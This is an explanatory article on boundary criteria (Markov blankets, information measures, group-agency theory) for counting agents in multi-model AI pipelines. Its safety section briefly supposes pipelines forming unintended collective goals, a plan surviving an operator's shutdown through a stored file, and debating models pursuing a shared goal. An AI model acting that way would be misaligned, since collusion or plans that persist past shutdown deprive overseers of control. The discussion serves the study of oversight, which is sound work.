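# Applying agent-boundary criteria to orchestrated multi-model AI pipelines

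## What the question is and what a multi-model pipeline consists of

An AI agent is usually defined as a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, often to reach a goal. Many products sold as AI agents contain more than one thing that might fit this definition. Their developers connect several language-model processes, along with search tools, files and databases, to do one job. The processes hand work to one another, vote on answers or read notes that others have left. Such an arrangement is a pipeline. The question is whether the agent is in one component, in the whole pipeline, in several overlapping units, or nowhere above the level of the components. A boundary criterion is a rule for deciding which set of components, if any, counts as one agent. Most of the candidate rules come from the study of organisms and human groups, and it is not obvious how they apply to software.

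Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its own research product in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). In one example, a user asks a research assistant for the names of all board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Suppose that three model processes share the work. The first splits the list of companies in two and starts the other two processes, one for each half. Each of these searches the web and sends back a list of names, and the first process merges the lists into an answer. The question is how many agents the user employed.

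It is natural to count three agents, one for each process. It is also natural to count one, since the user sent one request to one product and got one answer back. The count could also be one because only the first process is an agent and the other two serve it much as a search engine does. If the pipeline counts as an agent in addition to its three processes, there are four.

Published definitions of an agent differ. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, finds that the terminology "has not yet converged" and adopts a minimal definition, under which any component that takes a prompt and gives a response is an agent, with or without tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, require a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the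 outcome and repeats. All three processes in the job meet both definitions if each works in such a loop. But Anthropic's product also has a final process that matches the claims in a finished answer to their sources. If it does this in a single pass, it meets only Weber's definition.

Other writers would count fewer. Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, objects that researchers rebrand orchestrated applications as multi-agent systems, whereas in a genuine one the coordination arises from interaction and no central planner could have designed it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) more mildly suggests that many current systems may be distributed applications rather than multi-agent systems in the classical sense. Both sides agree on what the software does and dispute only what to call it. A boundary criterion improves on this dispute only if its result depends on something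 that can be checked in the system's behaviour.

### Why the count matters for safety

Developers often keep a component safe by limiting it to a narrow field and short tasks, with no memory of earlier tasks. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, worry that combining components can undo these limits. In one of their examples, one narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. Joined in a workflow that tests and iterates, they become able to design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any of the three alone. An older example comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. An "actor" with no foresight chooses actions and a passive "critic" scores them, yet the pair can learn to plan for the long term.

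The worry extends to goals. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each have the simple task of raising engagement or filtering out unpopular posts, but together push users' political views in one direction. They ascribe a goal to such a group only where doing so helps predict what the group does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from the same concern, that simpler agents "might inadvertently form a collective agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member. A developer who did not intend to build such an agent, and who tested each component for long-range goals and found none, would have no reason to look further.

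It is unclear how likely this is. Hammond and colleagues call their own discussion quite speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents. The demonstration they cited was a swarm of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central coordination. Expert opinion is mixed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment from one who suspects that people will lose track of millions of interacting agents, and another that describes multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own.

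The unit matters for a second reason, which applies even without collective goals. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An error in one process can spread to the next, and processes that run on similar models can share a blind spot and give the same wrong answer. Reid and colleagues (2026) conclude that governance has to target the system of interacting agents, because such failures cannot be broken down into failures of single agents.

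This is a good argument for testing the whole pipeline, but it does not show that the pipeline is an agent, since a power grid can also fail as a whole without pursuing anything. Whether the pipeline is an agent affects how to repair it. If the board members' names are wrong because one process passed its error to another, a check between the two may be enough. If the pipeline as a whole steers towards some outcome, replacing one part leaves that aim in place, and the remaining parts may make up for the loss. The aim can also survive a shutdown. If an operator ends all three processes but leaves a file containing their plan, the next process to read the file can resume the plan.

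In some designs, the models are not supposed to form a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point to debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method relies on the debaters being opponents, and its guarantees could fail if they pursued a shared goal.

### The parts of a pipeline

In one model call, software sends a language model a text prompt and receives text as output. Weber distinguishes three kinds of content in the prompt: a general instruction (such as to act as a helpful assistant), information about the present state (such as the conversation so far), and the task. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it produces its output, including the output itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used to train the model.

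In ordinary use, calling a model does not change it. A conversation has continuity only because the software copies the earlier exchange into the next prompt. This makes boundaries easier to draw, because a pipeline's memory is text stored outside the model, and one can say exactly which process has access to which text.

A model also cannot act by producing text alone. To search the web, it outputs a request that names a tool and gives the search terms. The surrounding software runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. Repeating these steps produces the loop of planning, acting and observing that Reid and colleagues require, and they call the software that runs the loop the harness. A model process is a series of calls to a model that share one context window, which fills up as the work proceeds. Several processes may run on the same model. Weber holds that the prompt determines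 an agent's identity and that the model behind it is in principle interchangeable. Reid and colleagues likewise count each running instance, with its own context, as a distinct agent.

The first process in the board-member job is an orchestrator. It divides the task, writes a prompt for each part and combines the results. The other two are subagents, model processes that each handle one sub-task in their own context window. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an ordinary subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator passes it only the prompt and gets back only its final message, which might be a summary of forty web pages the subagent read.

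The last part is the store, a file or database outside any context window. A single process may need one. In Anthropic's research product, for example, the orchestrator saves its plan to a store because the software cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A store is shared persistent memory when several processes read and write it and it outlasts each of them.

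Pipelines can also work without an orchestrator. Weber mentions designs in which processes divide the work among themselves through votes, auctions or a shared blackboard. Models and tools can also call one another as services through common protocols with no single controller, an arrangement called a service mesh. Central control is more common, at least in the 2025 case studies Weber cites. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few had deliberately connected their agents. Coding assistants that start workers for parallel sub-tasks were an exception.

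### From a pipeline to variables

Boundary criteria apply to quantities that change over time, so a diagram of boxes and arrows must first be translated into such quantities. Hammond and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a set of variables, such as the agents' actions and the state of their environment, plus rules for how these change, with the models' weights as fixed parameters. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) gives a matching scheme for a single agent, which at each time step receives an input, consults its memory and computes an output. For a pipeline, this means listing what each process reads and writes at each step, and what persists. The board-member job might look like this.

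| Step | Orchestrator | Subagent A | Subagent B | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request; writes a plan and two prompts | Not running | Not running | Plan |
| 2 | Waits | Reads its prompt; writes a search request | Reads its prompt; writes a search request | Plan, both transcripts |
| 3 | Waits | Reads web pages; writes a list of names | Reads web pages; writes a list of names | Plan, both transcripts |
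| 4 | Reads the plan and both lists; writes the answer | Ended | Ended | Plan, both transcripts, answer |

Each entry is a variable because its content could have been different. The user's request and the web pages are also variables, but they lie outside the pipeline. A macro variable is a quantity that belongs to no single process, such as the number of companies that still lack a list of board members, which depends on both subagents together.

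Statistical measures need countable values that recur, but a context window holds long passages of text that hardly ever repeat. The analyst therefore has to replace each text with something coarser, such as the number of names in it or whether it contains an error. A second practical difficulty is that the software between two processes can alter what passes through. Anthropic's harness, for example, scans a subagent's final message for text that imitates instructions and may insert a backslash or a warning line before the orchestrator reads it. What the subagent writes and what the orchestrator reads are therefore two variables, even if they are nearly always the same.

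The table is based on the design alone. It shows which variables can affect which others, but not how strongly. For example, subagent A's web pages can affect the orchestrator only through A's list. Measuring the strength of these effects requires records of actual runs. These records, which Reid and colleagues call traces, contain each agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and observations, along with the messages between agents. For most kinds of pipeline, only the design is available, so the verdict has to be inferred from how the components are connected.

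### Three criteria and three choices

Three kinds of criterion can then be applied to the variables. A Markov-blanket criterion counts a set of components as a unit if there is a boundary between its inside and its outside such that, once the boundary's state is known, neither side gives any further information about the other. An information criterion counts the set as a unit if its next state can be predicted mostly from its own present state. A criterion of group or collective agency counts it as a unit if it pursues goals of its own.

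Under any criterion, the verdict depends on three choices the analyst must make. One is which variables to record. Suppose that both subagents find the same faulty web page and return the same wrong name. An analyst who recorded the page can explain the agreement by it, but one who didn't will see no reason for the outputs to match and may take the two processes for parts of one unit. Analysts can't always choose freely what to record. Anthropic monitors the decision patterns and interaction structure of its research agents but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. From such records an analyst could tell which process called which, but could hardly tell whether one text determined another.

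The length of a time step matters just as much. If a step is one model call, subagent A lasts for several steps, and an analyst can compare its past with its future. If a step is one complete user request, A begins and ends within it and has no next state, so only the store and whatever else survives the request can count as lasting units. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the orchestrator waited for each set of subagents to finish, which made a round of delegation a natural step. According to the current documentation, a subagent runs in the background by default and its report arrives in a later turn, so the processes share no natural step and the analyst has to choose one.

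Finally, someone must choose which conditions to vary. Giving a pipeline the same request every time reveals little about which parts depend on which. If only the request varies, all the parts change together because they all work from it, so the pipeline can look more integrated than it is. Intervening on one part is more informative, for example by giving the orchestrator a false list in subagent A's name and seeing whether it then assigns subagent B a different task. Jørgensen and colleagues build such interventions into their definition, which requires a model that treats the group as one agent to still predict the group's behaviour after changes to its members. But they leave it to the context how a change to the members translates into a change to the supposed whole, and which changes can be translated at all. Two researchers could therefore apply the same definition correctly to the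 same pipeline and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different interventions.

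## How Markov blankets and information measures draw a boundary

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about many uncertain quantities, and it had nothing to do with agents. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off the alarm. A power surge can also set it off. When the alarm rings, another neighbour, Gloria, phones the owner. A causal graph has one variable for each of these events and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are its parents and its direct effects are its children, so the movement's parents are the burglar and the cat, and its only child is the alarm.

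The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For the movement, these are the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. An owner who knows all four learns nothing more from Gloria's call about whether anything moved. The surge belongs to the blanket, although surges and movements are otherwise unrelated, because once the owner knows the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

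The same idea applies to groups of variables. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write z for the inside, b for the blanket and s for everything else, and require that

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

For someone who knows b, in other words, the inside gives no information about the outside, or the reverse.

### Every model call has a blanket

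For a single model call in the board-member job, the inside is the computation that turns the prompt into the output text. The prompt is its parent and the output is its child. The user, the other processes and the store can affect the computation only through the prompt, and it can affect them only through the output, so the prompt and the output form a blanket. This follows from the design, so establishing it doesn't require running the pipeline.

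A spell-checker and a database query have blankets for the same reason. Any group of components has one too, because one can always collect the group's parents, children and children's other parents. Subagent A has a blanket, the two subagents together have one, and the whole pipeline has one that consists of the user's request, the web pages, the search requests and the answer. Every way of counting the agents in the job passes the test, so having a blanket is not enough to identify an agent. Beck and Ramstead, who base their method on blankets, similarly say that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system in two "and nothing else".

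The blanket around a call is also accurate only if the graph is. An unrecorded model update, like an unrecorded faulty web page, can make two subagents look connected. If the provider may have changed the model overnight, the model version is a parent of both computations, and the analyst has to add it to the blanket.

### Blankets over time and how they leak

A subagent makes many calls, so the graph needs a copy of each variable for every time step. Beck and Ramstead assume that the inside and the outside each change in response only to themselves and the boundary, while the boundary changes in response to all three. The inside and outside are then independent given the boundary's whole history, but generally not given only its present state. Suppose the orchestrator tells both subagents at the start to ignore subsidiaries. Two steps later the boundary contains only web pages, but both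 subagents still follow the instruction, so an analyst who sees only the present boundary will find them correlated, while one who has every message since the start will not. Pipelines are easier to study than cells in this respect because software can log every message.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch divides the boundary into a passive part, which the environment mainly controls, and an active part, which the interior mainly controls. These correspond to perceptions and actions. For a subagent, the passive part is its prompt and the results of its searches, and the active part is its search requests and its final message. The interior, which Critch calls the viscera, is whatever else the process carries from one step to the next, such as its reasoning so far.

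Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in each direction. Let I(X;Y | Z) be the number of bits that X gives about Y to someone who already knows Z, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Let V be the viscera, In and Out the passive and active parts of the boundary, and E the environment, with a prime for the next time step. His two terms then amount to

infiltration = I(V′,Out′ ; E | V,Out,In)

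exfiltration = I(In′,E′ ; V | Out,In,E)

Infiltration is how much knowing the environment's state improves a prediction of the system's next interior state and next action, beyond what has already come through the boundary. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Critch combines the values over time, for example by taking their average or maximum. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of his proposal, illustrates infiltration with airborne viruses that enter the body in ways a person cannot control, and exfiltration with brain waves that spread into the surroundings.

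In a pipeline, a leak might come from a shared folder that the analyst forgot to include in the boundary. If subagent A's reasoning changes because of a file that B left there, the analyst measures infiltration into A. If B's next step depends on private notes that A saved there, the analyst measures exfiltration from A. Adding the folder to the boundary removes both. Measuring leakage is therefore a good way to check whether a proposed boundary is complete, but it does not show that there is an agent behind it.

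Critch's definition of a living system requires more than a boundary. The interior and boundary must also together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. An ordinary subagent meets this requirement poorly because nothing it does is needed to maintain its boundary. The harness keeps the subagent's context separate and ends the process when the report is in.

### The disputes over blankets

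Much of the interest in blankets comes from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how living systems persist. Its supporters have used blankets to settle where an organism or a mind ends. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a model and helps a scientist decide which variables to consult, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets cannot establish that Friston blankets exist without further philosophical premises.

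In their reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz accept the danger but prefer a continuum between the two readings to a sharp distinction. Others thought the criticism too mild. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets, even if one accepts them, do not achieve what their supporters want. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether a mind extends beyond the body.

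Part of this dispute matters less for a pipeline, because its graph comes from the design rather than from a scientist's guess about hidden causes. But the graph's level of detail is still a choice, and the blankets are in different places when each node is a model call than when each node is a subagent.

Friston had argued in six steps that the inside of a Markov blanket comes to encode beliefs about the outside. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that papers on the principle used two different blanket conditions, neither of which implies the other, and that three of the six steps fail under both. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. Biehl and colleagues also note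 that later versions make a different claim, about the most likely internal state given the boundary, which their criticism does not address. Even so, the exchange is a reason not to infer, without separate evidence, that a subagent with a blanket has a model of the pipeline around it.

Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers with mathematical work in which the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. That work relaxes the definition to "soft" blankets, which need not separate the parts completely, and scores them with an index that is zero for a strict blanket. This may save the free energy principle from counterexamples, but it makes blankets less useful for finding agents, since nearly every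 large system would have one.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a blanket is a fixed set of variables, while agents can move. If the variables describe places in a meadow, and a grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of places contains the grasshopper and nothing else. The reply in the discussion of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* is that this objection applies only to blankets drawn on a given graph. Statistical independence can also hold between variables that refer to the grasshopper wherever it is, such as its hunger or the light that reaches it. Demski has since marked his post as no longer endorsed. One commenter asked how an AI system would find such variables, which seems the right question, since the blanket was supposed to help find the agent.

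Roles can move from one model process to another. An analyst who fixes the boundary to particular components will lose track of it when an orchestrator's plan passes through a store to a successor. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is meant to solve this problem. It labels every small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment, allows the labels to change from one moment to the next, and looks for the labelling under which the system as a whole follows the simplest rules. In their simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, where the flame keeps moving to new material, as well as a Newton's cradle, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system. A task handed from one process to the next is somewhat like that flame. But these are small physical simulations with numerical states, and it is an open question whether the method would work on a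 handful of dissimilar processes that exchange text.

### How well a system predicts itself

If nearly everything has a Markov blanket, the criterion must require more than separation. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) measure how much information a system's past contains about its own future. They wanted to identify biological individuals without relying on membranes or reproduction, so that the method might also work for ant colonies and societies.

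Their measures use Shannon's information theory. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Let S be the present state of the candidate system, S′ its next state, and E the present state of everything else. Then

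A* = I(S′;S)

nC = I(S′;E | S)

A = I(S′;S | E)

The quantity A*, which they call autonomy, is how much the system's present tells about its next state. Non-closure, nC, is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's present. If nC is zero, the system is informationally closed. The third quantity, A, gives the environment credit for everything it can predict and counts only what the system adds to that. The present states of system and environment together contain a fixed amount of information about S′, and one can split it in either order, so that

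A* + nC = A + I(S′;E)

The journal version, *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), renamed the measures but kept their formulas. A* became organismal individuality, A became colonial individuality and nC became environmental determination. The interpretation also changed. In 2014 a high value of A* − A indicated a community, whereas in 2020 a high value of A indicates a colony. Comparing studies by formula is therefore safer than comparing them by name.

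Non-closure (nC) resembles Critch's infiltration, but if the system includes its own passive boundary, nC also counts the new perceptions that arrive there, while infiltration leaves them out. A subagent that reads unpredictable web pages through its search tool then has a high nC but no infiltration. Its boundary is intact by Critch's measure, even though the high nC means that its surroundings largely determine its state.

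Mere storage also scores well on these measures. If nobody edits a file, its current state perfectly predicts its next one, and nothing outside influences it. If its content varies from one job to the next, the file has a high A* and an nC of zero, so by these measures it is the best individual in the pipeline. Krakauer and colleagues say that an individual should also have some mechanism that preserves it or corrects its errors. That requirement would exclude the file, but none of the three formulas includes it.

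### Enlarging the system

To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues propose starting with a small system and adding variables. If A* rises and nC falls, the added variable probably belongs to the individual. The analyst stops when further additions no longer improve the prediction.

It is difficult to know when to stop, because A* never falls. If ΔS is the part the analyst adds, the autonomy of the larger system is

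A* + I(ΔS′;S | S′) + I(S′,ΔS′;ΔS | S)

and neither added term can be negative. Take two processes with no connection, each of which keeps the result of its own fair coin toss. Each has an A* of 1 bit, and the pair has an A* of 2 bits, although nothing passes between them. On A* alone, the analyst would go on to absorb every process in the data centre that remembers anything.

Non-closure (nC) sometimes gives no reason to join two processes. If it is zero for each process and zero for the pair, joining them does not reduce it. But nC and A* can also conflict. Suppose that at each step a subagent receives 1 bit of unpredictable instruction from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator receives 10 bits of unpredictable request from the user. If the analyst treats the subagent and orchestrator as one unit, the 1 bit becomes internal and the 10 bits now enter from outside. A* rises by at least 1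 bit, which supports the larger unit, but nC rises from 1 bit to 10, which counts against it.

In 2020 Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged that their measures of individuality cannot find precise boundaries without a penalty on system size, and they did not propose one. The result depends on the size of that penalty. At half a bit per added component, the two unconnected processes become one unit, while at one and a half bits they remain separate. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the idea to groups of species, instead requires that any addition make the unit worse at predicting itself. A* would need some correction to meet this condition, which requires a measure that can fall as components are added.

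There are also many possible boundaries to search. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2^n − 2 ways. A pipeline with an orchestrator, two subagents and a store has 14 possible divisions, and one with twenty components has over a million.

### Two examples in bits

Small examples show what affects the measures. Suppose a subagent keeps a yes-or-no note and receives a message of 0 or 1 at every step. It flips the note if the message is 1 and leaves it alone if the message is 0. This is the exclusive-or function, S′ = S XOR E, where S is the current note, E is the message, and S′ is the updated note. The note and the message are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its values.

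The present note alone does not help predict the next one, because the message is as likely to flip it as not, so A* is 0. Once the message is also known, the next note is certain, so nC is 1. The message alone does not help either, so I(S′;E) is 0, and adding the present note supplies the full bit, so A is 1. In the 2020 terminology, the subagent has no organismal individuality and the maximum colonial individuality for one bit. If the sender chooses its messages by tossing a coin, joining the sender to the subagent raises A* from 0 to 1 and lowers nC from 1 to 0, so the enlargement procedure ranks the pair above the subagent alone.

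In the second example, the orchestrator tells a subagent whether to list board members by full name or by initials. It repeats the same instruction in every prompt during a job, but half of all jobs use full names and half use initials. The subagent follows the latest prompt. An analyst who reads the logs finds that the format of one list perfectly predicts the format of the next, so A* is 1. The orchestrator's instruction adds nothing to this prediction, so nC is 0. The subagent therefore looks autonomous and closed.

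Now a researcher tosses a coin before each prompt to decide which instruction it will contain. The format of the next list then depends entirely on the instruction, and the format of the last list no longer helps predict it. A* is 0 and nC is 1, which reverses the earlier verdict even though the subagent has not changed.

A different subagent could pick up the format from the first prompt and ignore all later instructions. Its logs would be identical to those of the obedient subagent, but it would keep behaving the same way when the researcher randomises the instructions.

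| Case | A* | nC | A | I(S′;E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that a message may flip (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obedient subagent, logs only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obedient subagent, instruction randomised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stubborn subagent, logs only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stubborn subagent, instruction randomised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More logging would not distinguish the two subagents, because the logs contain no case in which the instruction differs from the previous format. Only an intervention creates such a case. Krakauer and colleagues knew that closure does not require causal independence, only that the system's own state already predicts whatever the environment does to it.

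A simulation in the 2020 version shows the same effect in a noisier form. It contains a system and an environment with one binary variable each, and how strongly the environment drives the system is adjustable. Strong driving gave a high nC when the environment was random, but a high A* and low values of nC and A when the environment had a memory of its own. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as a system that has adapted to its environment and internalised the information. That may fairly describe an organism, but it would be wrong for the obedient subagent, which has internalised nothing and follows whatever it reads.

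Observation and intervention can thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a comment on the Markov blanket dispute, argues that flexible definitions of blankets hide this difference. Which conclusion matters depends on the operator's purpose. An operator can rely on the logs to predict whether the format will stay the same in normal use, but has to intervene to find out whether replacing the orchestrator would change the subagent's behaviour.

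### Redundancy and synergy

The obedient subagent's logs give A* and I(S′;E) the same bit. Its own past and the orchestrator's instruction both reveal the next format, and the measures cannot say to whom the information belongs. Partial information decomposition is an attempt to sort this out. It divides what two sources tell about a target into four parts: redundancy, which each source carries alone; synergy, which only the two together carry; and the information unique to each source. With the system and the environment as sources and S′ as the target,

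A* = redundancy + unique to the system

nC = synergy + unique to the environment

A = synergy + unique to the system

I(S′;E) = redundancy + unique to the environment

In extreme cases, these equations are enough to determine the parts. None of the parts is negative, so an A* of 0 in the flipped-note example rules out redundancy and anything unique to the note. An I(S′;E) of 0 rules out anything unique to the message, so the whole bit must be synergy. By the same reasoning, the obedient subagent's logs contain one bit of redundancy, and after the researcher randomises the instructions, that bit is unique to the orchestrator.

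Only three of the four equations are independent, so they are usually not enough to determine the four unknowns, and someone has to supply a formula for one of the parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources carry separately. They caution that this formula suits variables that follow a bell curve and may not be appropriate for others.

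The formula can give a misleading result for the board-member job. Suppose that subagent A finds out whether one company has changed its chair, subagent B does the same for another company, and the two answers are independent with even odds. The orchestrator's answer reports both, so it contains 2 bits. The natural description is that each subagent contributes 1 unique bit. But each source carries 1 bit about the answer, so the formula gives a redundancy of 1 bit. That leaves 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, even though the subagents worked on different companies and never interacted.

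Other formulas avoid this result but have different drawbacks. They start from different requirements, and Riedl and Rosas report that some of these requirements are incompatible, so no formula can satisfy them all. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing a formula to suit the data and the problem. Krakauer and colleagues use the decomposition only to explain their measures, which do not depend on the choice of formula. When a verdict about a pipeline does depend on that choice, a researcher should at least report the result from another formula.

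The full decomposition is also infeasible for six or more sources, because the number of parts grows quickly as sources are added. Researchers therefore compute it for pairs or triplets, as Riedl did in experiments with groups of ten models, or compute a single number that gives the balance of synergy and redundancy. The estimates also depend on how much data there is.

Riedl and Rosas would call a system "emergent" only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes of its task. This is a sensible minimum. Perfectly synchronised clones can provide only redundant information, so a group of them fails the test however well it performs. But synergy is far from sufficient for agency, since even a single exclusive-or gate has the maximum synergy possible for a one-bit output. The distinction between redundancy and synergy is perhaps more useful for predicting how a pipeline will fail.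 Redundant information survives the loss of a component, whereas synergistic information may be lost if any one of its sources fails.

### Identical copies

Identical subagents pose a more basic problem. If a developer starts two subagents on the same model with the same prompt, turns off all randomness, and both receive the same search results, their transcripts will be identical. Each subagent's behavior can then be predicted perfectly from the other's, just as it can from its own. Beck and Ramstead would class the two as the same type of object because their boundaries have the same history, but this does not settle whether they are one agent or two.

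*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) starts from this problem. It studies cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same simple rule, and measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. Given one of two exact copies of a pattern, a program needs only a few more bits to produce the other, so their contents don't distinguish them. Disturbing them does, because a change to one copy alters its own future but need not alter the other's.

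He turns this into two conditions. One region transmits to a later region if a short program can find the later region and, for at least three quarters of possible changes to the earlier region, one can recover the change from the later region with few additional bits. One region is separated from another if, for at least three quarters of possible changes to the first, almost no information about the change reaches the second. An individual at a given time is then a group of continuing patterns between which changes can pass, directly or through intermediaries.

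Doubrovinski also proves that neither information nor intervention is enough without the other. For information, he builds two automata that contain the same two copies and produce exactly the same run. In one, nothing ever passes between the copies. In the other, every cell has a second component that moves steadily to the right. These components are all zero, so the movement has no visible effect, but a change to the left copy's second components would reach the right copy in full. Any criterion that depends only on the run, whatever information measure it uses, must give the same result for both automata.

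The proof for intervention uses two automata in which a pattern moves across the grid. One carries any change to the pattern forward intact, and the other reduces the change in each cell to a single bit. Both give the same record of which changes have an effect and where, so telling them apart requires measuring how much of the change arrives.

These theorems are about deterministic grids, but a language-model pipeline normally samples its output at random, so a researcher would have to fix the random seeds or repeat each run many times. The intervention conditions, however, do not depend on the unusual measure of information. Doubrovinski shows that, apart from the information needed to locate the later region, one can replace that measure with a count of how many different changes lead to the same response.

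To test the two identical subagents, the researcher would alter a sentence in one's context window and check whether the other's transcript changes. If it doesn't, they are two units despite their identical contents. If the alteration reaches the other process through a shared file, and most of it can be recovered there, this is evidence that they are one unit. The number of units can also change during a job. If a developer copies a process's context window halfway through and lets both copies continue, an alteration made before the copying reaches both, but a later one reaches only the copy in which it was made. By Doubrovinski's definition, one individual has then divided into two.

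## When a group of models counts as an agent with its own goals

A file that nobody edits scores well on autonomy and closure, and a spell-checker has a Markov blanket, but neither has a goal. Philosophers who study companies, courts and states start from goals instead. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that some organised groups are agents over and above their members. Their idea of an agent is simple enough to apply to machines, and their motivating example is a robot.

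*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that has representational states (beliefs about how things are) and motivational states (goals for how things should be), and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For example, a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all these conditions. To count as an agent, a group must meet them as a whole. Its beliefs and goals must be consistent enough to guide action, and it must revise its beliefs when new information arrives, though its members may still disagree with each other. List also regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware.

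### Beliefs and goals in a pipeline

A single subagent in the board-member job plausibly meets these conditions. Its context window holds a task and a record of what it has found so far, and the harness turns its requests into searches. If it reads that a director has resigned, it removes the name. But a sentence in its context window is not automatically a belief, because the subagent may not act on it. For example, it may write that it has covered every company in its half and then search for three more. A researcher can test whether a sentence guides the subagent by changing the sentence and checking whether the next action changes.

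Philosophers disagree about how much such a test would prove. Daniel Dennett holds that something is an agent if one can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List takes successful prediction only as good evidence that the entity has the beliefs and goals attributed to it. On his view, a researcher would also want to know which text or internal state serves as the belief.

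The plan and the lists of names could serve as the whole pipeline's beliefs, the user's request as its goal and the answer as its action. But the orchestrator reads or writes all of these. List describes a group agent as a new locus of agency, distinct from that of any member, so it is not enough for one member to have the beliefs and goals. He thinks we can justifiably ascribe agency to a group when we cannot otherwise explain its behaviour, as when economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit. We gain nothing by ascribing goals to the pedestrians on a street as a group. Workers on strike act together, but List holds that the agents are still the individual workers.

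Pipelines are a hard case for ascribing goals to a group because their traces already explain, process by process, everything they did. Ascribing a goal to the whole pipeline is worthwhile only if the goal gives a simpler way to predict what the pipeline would do in changed conditions. A group's view can also differ from every member's view, which matters most for panels that vote.

### Accounts based on shared intentions

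Other philosophers begin with the members' intentions. Michael Bratman argues that two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each intends to do so through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. The plans don't fit if one insists on red and the other on blue. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's research, of how individuals synchronise their intentions.

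These accounts explain how several agents act together, but List denies that acting together is enough to create a further agent. Members of a company may also carry out its policy without sharing its aims. A pipeline could therefore meet List and Pettit's conditions but fail Bratman's, or the reverse.

In the board-member job, subagent A cannot intend that "we" compile the list if nothing it reads mentions subagent B. A developer could change this by adding a few sentences to each prompt that state the joint goal, describe the other subagent's part, and say that the other has received the same text. If A then avoided repeating B's searches and took over companies that B could not finish, the two would behave as Bratman's conditions require. It is less clear whether they would have intentions in his sense, because he had in mind human planners, whose commitments last, while an ordinary subagent's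 commitment ends with its context window.

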